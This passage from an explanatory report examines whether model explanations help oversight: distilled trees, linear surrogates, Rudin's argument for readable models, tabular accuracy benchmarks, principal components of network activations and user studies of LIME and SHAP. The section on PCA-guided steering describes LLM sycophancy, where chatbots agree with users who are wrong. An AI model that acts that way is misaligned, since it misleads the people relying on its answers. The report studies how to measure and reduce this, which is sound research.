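To verify their drone controllers, Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with random elements. They set 18 requirements, and the five-drone team met 16, including all five on safety. The calculated chance of a collision during a mission of up to 200 steps was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The team failed a requirement on dividing up roles, and its calculated chance of finding all three targets was 43.8%, below the required 50%.

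Even for the trees, these figures are partly estimates. PRISM could not handle all the drones at once, so the researchers checked them in pairs and modelled the rest of the team statistically, from 1,000 simulated missions. For a team of seven, they calculate that errors in the pairwise estimates could total as much as 1.68 percentage points, more than the 1% limit. The results also assume that drones start at random positions.

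To carry a result over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound:

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + H · ε

Here H is the number of decisions in a mission and ε is the share of them on which the tree and network disagree. With 200 decisions and 2.1% disagreement, H · ε is 4.2, the expected number of disagreements in a full mission. The bound assumes that any one of these could cause a collision, so it puts the risk at no more than 420%. A risk can never exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous, as the researchers acknowledge.

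The bound guarantees a collision risk below 1% only if the tree and the network disagree on at most about one decision in 28,600. Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 decisions, too few to establish such close agreement even if they had found no disagreements.

The researchers therefore simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks. The collision rate was 0.2%, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. The networks found all three targets in 48.2% of missions, 4.4 percentage points more than calculated. The simulation is decent evidence that collisions are rare with these networks under these conditions, but the researchers could have run it without any trees.

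Verification is much more useful if the tree makes the decisions, as with the corrected Pong tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest their tree as a candidate for this role, but they have not verified it, and in one scenario it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. They say it would need independent safeguards.

A bank supervisor might prove that a distilled tree never refuses an applicant with a debt below 10,000. The proof holds for the network only if the tree and the network agree on every such applicant. An exact conversion guarantees this, but a tree with 98% fidelity could still differ from the network on some of them.

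### Close to the network, far from the truth

In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the real costs, compared with 0.78 for the formula fitted directly to those costs. He calls the R² against the network the linearity score, because it measures how much of a network's behaviour a straight-line formula can reproduce. As a check, he trained a network on a wavy curve. The network fitted the curve almost perfectly (0.98), and its linearity score was about zero, as expected.

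The table gives fuller results from his distribution-shift test on California house prices, which used the middle 80% of incomes for training. The errors are typical prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

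The surrogate was more accurate than the network at the highest incomes. At the lowest incomes, its fidelity fell by more than half, yet the network's lead in accuracy shrank. Eshbaugh takes the low fidelity there as a sign that the network's behaviour is far from linear. R² also drops when the network's predictions vary less, which could explain part of the fall.

The study tested linear surrogates, and the numbers may be quite different for trees, which can fit curved relationships that linear models can't. The general point does seem to apply to trees, though. The power-grid tree disagreed with its network in more than a fifth of situations and still performed better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings for student models that are themselves neural networks.

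### Rudin's case for using a readable model

If a simple model fitted to the data predicts better than one fitted to the network, an overseer might ask whether the bank needs the network. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that in most such settings it doesn't. She says that when the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending or criminal justice, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the method did.

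Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can be sure which ones. Officials and applicants can compare the two outputs to find cases where they differ, but this doesn't answer Rudin's further objection that a surrogate can reproduce the decisions while using different features.

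Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear in those features and may not use race at all. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a surrogate such as ProPublica's model can give weight to race even if COMPAS does not. If a defendant were told "you are high-risk because you are black", that might be true only of the surrogate.

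Rudin's alternative is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Having fewer inputs also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms contain at least one error, compared with 3% of three-entry forms.

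The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one against neural networks. As Rudin says, COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it instead of keeping it a trade secret.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy today

The most direct reply to Rudin is that the network may simply be more accurate. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark for data in tables, the kind banks use, which its maintainers keep up to date. One of its measures is "improvability", which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings for October 2026, with 99 methods and 51 datasets:

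| Method | Improvability |
|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained model, ranked first | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, an ensemble of trees | 17.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 21.2% |
| Linear model | 34.6% |

The last three are versions with tuned settings. The explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model from the card-fraud example, adds up separate effects.

*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. In lending, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. If a readable model has an AUC of 0.80, it gets 20 of every 100 such pairs wrong. A method that cut this error by 21% would get about 16 wrong. For a bank with many customers, that difference is substantial, and some of the people affected are applicants whom the readable model would wrongly refuse.

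This gap has grown since June 2025, when the figure for tuned LightGBM was 9.0%, half what it is now. Part of the increase comes from having more competitors, since each new method may beat the old ones on some dataset. But most of the top places now belong to models pretrained on many tables. Rudin's claim that complex models offer little on structured data therefore looks weaker than it did in 2018. It still holds up fairly well for the older complex methods, because LightGBM is only slightly ahead of the explainable boosting machine.

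Averages over 51 datasets don't establish how models will compare at any particular bank. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested heart-disease screening on more than 88,000 people and found an AUC of 0.843 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.844 for a pretrained model. The explainable boosting machine scored everyone in 0.1 seconds, while the pretrained model took about 19 minutes.

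Models described as "readable" also vary widely in size. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that explainable boosting machines matched ensembles of trees across 40 datasets, but averaged 2,278 components on the real datasets. Two smaller models, with roughly a hundred components, trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC. The TabArena standings include no standalone decision trees, so they don't show what a bank would lose by switching to a model that an official could trace by hand.

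As a possible compromise, the bank could train an accurate network, distill it into a student, and use the student to make decisions. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) found that students sometimes outperform their pretrained teachers. However, the successful students were ensembles of trees, which run faster than their teachers but are not much easier to read.

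### When the overseer cannot choose the model

Rudin's advice is mainly for people who build or buy models. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) replies that if a system is already in place, or its internals are inaccessible, an explanation added afterwards is the only kind available. An official who has to review a refusal this afternoon can't wait for the bank to develop another model. A distilled tree may be better than nothing, provided the official also sees how often it is wrong about refusals.

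The long-term effect may be worse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin also co-wrote, warns that plausible explanations lend authority to black boxes and discourage the search for readable models that are just as accurate. For example, a bank that can show its supervisor a convincing tree has less reason to replace the network with a readable model.

The applicant has no say in the model either, and often has to rely on an explanation from the other side in the dispute. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that explanations added afterwards are of very limited use here, because the provider can choose among many defensible explanations for the same decision. The paper predicts that readable models will be harder to manipulate, but reports that no known research has tested this.

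A regulator could adopt one of two proposals from Rudin. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, but given the current accuracy gap, more banks could now argue that no such model exists. The weaker would make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so the supervisor could still compare that accuracy with the network's.

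That figure is informative only if the bank has made a serious attempt to build a readable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with the simplest models and measuring what each increase in complexity gains. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as loan approval. A bank that got poor results from one readable method would therefore not have shown that the others perform worse than its network.

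## Principal components tested against known computations

Researchers have used principal components to study neural networks since at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used them to trace the activations of a small network as it processed sentences word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Unlike a distilled tree, a component makes no predictions that researchers can compare with the network's. To test whether the leading components show what a network computes, they therefore need a network whose computation they already know.

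### Two answers, one of them hard to see

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question is whether one particular input is a one, and the hard question is whether four other inputs contain an odd number of ones. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly, even for lists they had not seen, and computed both answers from the last layer of activations in the same way.

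In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy answer accounts for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard answer for about 5%. A plot of the first two components shows two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, with the values of the hard answer mixed together in both. An analyst who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network had learned one simple rule.

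The researchers then kept only the leading components of the activations. With two components, the network's answers to the easy question were still all correct, but its answers to the hard one were no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four. In networks with more easy questions to answer, the answer to the hard question depended on even later components.

Features that accounted for a small share of the variance could still have a large effect on the output. For each question, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical activations for "yes" and "no" and added multiples of it to the network's activations. This reversed the answer to that question without changing the other, and reversing the hard answer took a smaller change to the activations. The toy lender's first component missed its debt unit in the same way, but its activations were arranged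 by hand, while these networks learned theirs in training.

### Where the imbalance comes from

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. The easy answer's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest at the hard question. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

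A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways. A simpler version of the hard question is whether exactly one of two inputs is a one. To answer it, a network could use one unit for "at least one" and another for "both", or one unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second".

| Inputs that are ones | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
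| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

If the four rows are equally common, the final answer accounts for only a third of the variance in either pair of units, even though the units' only purpose is to compute that answer. The rest comes from differences between cases with the same answer. A unit that copies a single input doesn't vary between cases with the same answer, so the answer accounts for all of its variance.

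To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that depended in any way on the four inputs behind the hard question. A large gap remained, but it disappeared when they also trained the network on the hard question first.

Rare features also get less of the variance. In another experiment, features that were present in 10% of cases took up less than equally difficult features present in 50%, though the network again learned all of them. Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a share p of cases has a feature, and the activations of those cases lie a distance d from the rest, the feature adds

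p · (1 − p) · d²

to the variance. At the same distance, a warning sign that appears in 1% of loan applications adds about a twenty-fifth as much as one that appears in half of them. The bank may still refuse everyone who has it.

Hard features don't always have less variance than easy ones, so an analyst can't correct for these biases by assuming that they do. In one image task, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour in a ResNet, a common type of network, although shape was the slowest feature to learn. Some training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature in the small networks. Lampinen and colleagues mention homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the patterns in those numbers may reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

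### A simplified model on familiar and unfamiliar cases

If the leading components capture what matters, a network that keeps only those components should behave like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. At each position in a text, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. The earlier positions whose keys best match the query have the most influence on the prediction.

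The transformers learned to complete strings of nested brackets of 20 types, such as "([])[]". To choose the right closing bracket, a transformer has to find the matching opening bracket, which was at least ten positions back in the test. Friedman and colleagues took the keys and queries for 1,000 training strings, found their main directions with the calculation that underlies PCA, and kept only the first few.

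With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket strings that had appeared in training. On new strings, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The leading directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth of nesting, which are enough for familiar strings but not for harder ones.

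Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its single best match, a change that does not involve principal components. The simplified network did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A supervisor who tested a simplified copy of a bank's model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the model itself performs.

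The researchers repeated the test on larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions and tested them on Java and three other languages. They cut the keys and queries of one attention head (one of the parallel units that do this matching) from 64 dimensions to 16, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same when the original network was right. Agreement was higher on Java than on the new languages. It dropped most when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one head that appears to do this copying, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. There was no such gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

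These models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that including unfamiliar cases when computing the directions might help. That would not recover a feature with too little variance to appear in the leading components. It also would not help a bank that doesn't yet know how next year's applicants will differ.

### A component made by one token

The formula above also implies that a handful of cases can supply almost all the variance if d is large enough. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this happens in many language models. Some models produce enormous activations at a few tokens, often the first one in a text, and other positions attend to those tokens when nothing else is more relevant. The table shows the first component's share of the variance in a middle layer, recalculated after leaving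 out certain tokens. Special tokens are markers that the software adds, for example at the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

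In GPT-2, at most 128 of the 9,811 tokens (1.3%) were in first position. For so few tokens to account for 96.7% of the variance, they must lie roughly 50 times as far from the other tokens as those tokens typically lie from their own average. The first component therefore mainly separates the start of a text from everything else, and a plot along it would show the first tokens as a distant cluster and the rest as a dense one.

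Dropping the first position barely reduces the first component's share in Pythia-160M or Qwen-2.5-7B. The result also depends on whether the software adds the model's usual start marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Gemma-2-2B without it, the first component's share was only 8.8% even before they dropped the first position. With Llama, leaving out the marker made dropping the first position less effective, and the share was still 91.3% afterwards. A more general remedy is to exclude tokens by activation size. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with activations more than five times the median size cut the share from 99.7% to 2.9%.

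These components affect the models' predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's first component with its overall average, the model's error in predicting the next token rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they instead used the average for each position in the text, the error stayed at 3.93. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on this component, but it appears to hold almost nothing about the text beyond each token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the first component with its average for each position raised the error from 2.58 to 4.44, so that component also holds other information.

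A dominant component also inflates other scores. Sparse autoencoders, a form of sparse dictionary learning, rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions, and researchers often judge them by the share of variance they reproduce. If an autoencoder rebuilds the first component almost perfectly, then

error outside the first component ≈ total error / (1 − first component's share)

If the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance, a total error of 1% means that a third of the remaining variance is missing. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the first component. A supervisor who saw only the 99.96% figure would think that almost nothing was missing.

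### Finding and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares PCA with other ways of finding a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in a network's activations. It covers two Gemma models and 500 concepts per test. Each method had 144 short training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. For PCA, the researchers used the first component of the activations from the texts that contained it.

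The detection score below is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, the researchers shifted the activations along the direction each method found, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
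| Classifier trained on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA did worse at detecting concepts than a simple word count, which doesn't use the model. This may be partly because PCA first subtracts the average. If every text mentions the bridge, the subtraction removes much of what the texts have in common, and the first component shows how they differ. But adding the texts without the concept made no significant difference, so the concept was probably not the main source of variation in the mixed set either. Wu and colleagues call PCA's score impressive for a method that uses no labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat the simple baselines at steering.

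PCA does better when researchers don't rely on the first component alone. *MIB* (2025) tests whether a method can locate a single step of a calculation, such as carrying a one from the units to the tens, which 17 + 25 requires and 30 + 47 does not. If an analyst has found where the network stores the carry, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers train a program on examples to select which components to copy, and it can pick one with very little variance if it has the right effect.

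Even so, *MIB* found that components were generally no better for this purpose than the network's individual activations, and that a method that learns its directions from the known calculation did best. One exception is a comparison in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), where PCA had the best score for a single layer, 56 against 55 for a sparse autoencoder, though it was a point behind on average across layers. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces a method that beat PCA by 3 to 16 points on one set of tasks, but on multiple-choice questions beat it only for Gemma. PCA can therefore be a reasonable way to divide up the activations, even where the order of its components is a poor guide to what matters.

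### A structure predicted in advance

In the most convincing success for PCA, researchers worked out what it should find before they looked. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden random processes. Each token stood for a combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the data explicitly showed that there were five processes.

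To predict the next token well, the network has to track the likely state of each process. It could track them separately, with two dimensions for each and ten in total, or it could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. The theory predicts that covering 95% of the variance would take 10 components for separate tracking and 135 for combinations. The networks needed about 100 components before training and 11 after, which fits separate tracking closely and rules out the alternative.

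Shai and colleagues then varied one process at a time while holding the others fixed, and used PCA to find the directions that responded. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other, as the theory predicted.

They also replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking lose useful information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training, but with enough noise they later used more. An analyst who counted components early on would have missed structure that the finished network relied on.

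The variance figures are informative here because the question was how many dimensions the network uses, and two theories predicted very different numbers. The networks were small and the data artificial. Shai and colleagues think it is plausible that larger models work the same way, but nobody can calculate the expected number for a commercial model beforehand.

### Components of sycophancy

Without a prediction, analysts have to name the components afterwards. Chen, Feng and colleagues studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026). They wrote 200 pairs of prompts in which the same final answer either agreed with a user's mistaken opinion or contradicted it, and recorded the difference in activations within each pair. They kept the first 100 or 150 components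 of these differences, depending on the model.

One steering method subtracts an average from a model's activations, then multiplies the part that lies along these components by β² and the rest by β. Raising β made three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters more honest, and lowering it made them more sycophantic. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, while the four comparison methods often had erratic effects.

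The components were hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues looked up the words that each of the first ten components favoured most. One end of a component tended to favour words of analysis, such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The other end favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", along with scraps of computer code, such as "MockMvc", that have no evident connection to sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the components capture sycophancy "alongside noise".

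Successful steering does not confirm the labels either. The method stretches or shrinks activations along the components without pushing them towards either end, so it would work identically if the two ends were swapped. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the method by its observed effect and make no claim about the mechanism. When they kept only the part of the activations along the components, honest and sycophantic answers both fell to nearly zero for some models at the highest setting, but removing most of a model's activations might well break it whatever the components mean. They varied the layer, the number of components and the exponents, but a comparison with randomly chosen directions would also have shown whether these particular components matter.

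### What a high share of variance supports

Suppose a bank shows its supervisor a plot of its network's activations and reports that two components explain 95% of the variance. The supervisor can conclude that the two components reconstruct those activations with little squared error, for those cases and in those units. The 95% does not show that the network relies on the two components, or that it could work without the remaining 5%.

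Before interpreting the plot further, the supervisor should ask for the component's share of variance to be recalculated without special tokens, placeholder records and the few cases with the largest activations. If the share falls from 97% to 4%, as it did in GPT-2, the component described the excluded cases and the plot needs to be redone.

The bank should also report the first component's share of the variance after rescaling, because the share depends on how the activations are scaled. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the first component holds 64% of the variance. Before predicting the next token, the model rescales the activations at each token to a common size, which reduces the share to 6%. The 6% figure describes what the output stage receives.

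An untrained copy of the network provides a baseline. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, the first component never held much more than 5% of the variance in any layer, so training produced the 92% found in the trained model. That doesn't make the component meaningful, since training also produces outliers. The baseline is most useful when it matches the trained network. In the experiment with two questions, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy answer from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so finding it in a trained network is not evidence that training put it there.

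None of these checks involves the bank's decisions. To test whether the plot omits anything important, the bank has to replace the activations with their two-component version, run the rest of the network, and count how many decisions change. It should count refusals separately and include applicants unlike those used to compute the components. If hardly any decisions change, the two components are a fair summary of how the network treats those applicants. If many change, those decisions depend on the 5% of the variance that the plot leaves out.

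## Experiments with the people who read explanations

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still give its reader a wrong idea of how the model behaves. Experiments with readers show how often this happens. They measure several outcomes, and an explanation that improves one may not improve the others.

### What the experiments measure

Some experiments ask people to predict a model's output for a new case (forward simulation), or to see its decision on one case and predict how it would treat an altered version (counterfactual simulation). Others test whether people notice the model's errors, make better decisions with its help, or feel they understand it.

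An official can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who knows the toy lender's formula can predict all its decisions but can't tell from the formula that a clerk typed a debt of 30,000 instead of 20,000.

The accuracy of joint decisions can also be misleading, because it may not show whether a person is checking the model's decisions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. An official who accepts every decision also gets 90 right. So does an official who checks the decisions, correcting six of the model's ten errors but overturning six of its correct decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment on loan approval, therefore also gives a separate score for the cases in which a person's initial choice differed from the model's advice.

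*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes between understanding an explanation and understanding the model. It lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and only two that measured reliance, meaning willingness to hand control to the machine. It is easy to ask people how much they trust a model, but a high rating is good only if the model is trustworthy.

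### Finding a bad classifier with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first user studies of LIME. One study used the classifier from the earlier example, which partly relied on words such as "Posting". The classifier was 94% accurate on test messages but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages.

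Online workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six messages with up to six highlighted words each. They chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. The researchers tested 100 people with each of several ways of choosing and explaining messages. Participants were generally good at picking the better classifier, although anyone who went by test accuracy would have picked the worse one. They did better when a program chose messages that covered many different influential words than when it chose at random.

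Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to call any animal photographed on snow a wolf and any other a husky. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without the explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. These faults are also easy to recognise once LIME highlights them, since people know without training that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Few people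 could tell at a glance that a credit model gives debt the wrong weight.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested prediction more strictly. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, which the researchers required because the explanations involve conditional probabilities. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and repeated the predictions. The new cases came without explanations because these could have given away the answers. The researchers also balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by guessing the correct answer instead of the model's output.

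The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

| Method | Census records (71% before) | Film reviews (63% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Path to the nearest reversal found | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| Similar past case | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. Each cell also had only a handful of students. The result is encouraging for LIME on data like a bank's, but the experiment needs repeating.

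Students gave the combined explanation some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help them. In the counterfactual test, ratings did not predict how useful an explanation was.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues examined what happens when explanations are partly wrong. They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of jagged curves, each with a hidden peak or valley. A simulated AI labelled the curve A for a peak and B for a valley, and a coloured band was meant to mark the part of the curve behind the decision. The researchers shifted the band so that it overlapped that part fully or only partly. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the label for 20 more, where guessing would score 50%.

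| Overlap with the true region | Average score | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in scores between the 100% and 85% explanations was too uncertain to confirm. Scores were close to guessing with the 70% explanations, so going down to 55% made no meaningful difference. Even with perfect explanations, some people did very well while others did little better than chance. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong rule, so a supervisor who can predict a model's decisions may still be wrong about the reasons for them.

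People's ratings of the explanations tracked their scores only when the explanations were fully correct. This fits Hase and Bansal's result. It is worrying because readers most need to notice their own confusion when an explanation is wrong. But the percentages measure overlap on a curve, so they cannot be compared directly with LIME's fidelity scores on a credit model.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

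In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a straight-line formula. Some saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the experiment.

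In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than other participants, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two of the 12 apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these errors than people who couldn't.

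The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the errors better in an experiment where they estimated the price before seeing the model. A bank could ask officials to record their own judgement first and could flag unusual applicants, perhaps using the reconstruction error from a principal component analysis. The experiment did not test that kind of flag.

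These results complicate Rudin's case for readable models, because people who can see how a model works may still overlook its mistakes.

Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies found that explanations based on rules or examples often persuaded people to rely on incorrect predictions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment on income prediction by Chen and colleagues. Example-based explanations improved people's accuracy when the model was right, but feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance. Other experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the type of explanation.

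### Data scientists and planted faults

Training does not reliably prevent misreading. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six used a readable model that adds up separate effects, and five used SHAP with an ensemble of trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that might reveal them.

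| Planted problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| The age 38 replaced the real age of a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for weekly working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which might not suit a model used today | 10 of 11 |

The last problem was the easiest because the researchers asked directly whether the model would work on current data, which a person could answer without looking at any chart.

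Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards putting the model into use even after noticing something suspicious, or when the researchers gave them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less. Some participants trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available, which is a poor reason to trust an explanation of a particular model.

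### What lay readers add to a chart

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people in the applicant's position, none trained in machine learning, about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. All nine could read from a SHAP chart which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also used the chart to decide which way a feature should change. One reasoned that the features with negative numbers "were low and we need to increase them".

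For the toy lender's applicant at (4, 3), SHAP gave −1.22 for income and −0.97 for debt. By this reasoning, the applicant should increase both, but taking on more debt would lower the score further.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would reverse the outcome, led to a different mistake. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the suggested change were the most important in the original decision. Seeing several explanations together didn't reliably help. People tended to choose a favourite and either treat the others as confirmation or ignore them.

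In an online experiment with 316 participants, Xuan and colleagues asked some questions that could be answered from the explanation and some that couldn't. Participants could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Those given only a SHAP chart and a short note answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. A separate group, given only a chart of how the score changes as one feature varies, recognised 16.4% of the questions that couldn't be answered from their chart.

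Among people with the SHAP chart, a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits raised the two scores to 79.2% and 49.7%. People used the chatbot before the test but not during it, so they had learned something from it. Their scores on the answerable questions also rose, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. Another version of the chatbot, which also supplied an explanation that did answer the person's question, raised the overall score with the SHAP chart to 76%, compared with 61.5% for the version that only stated limits.

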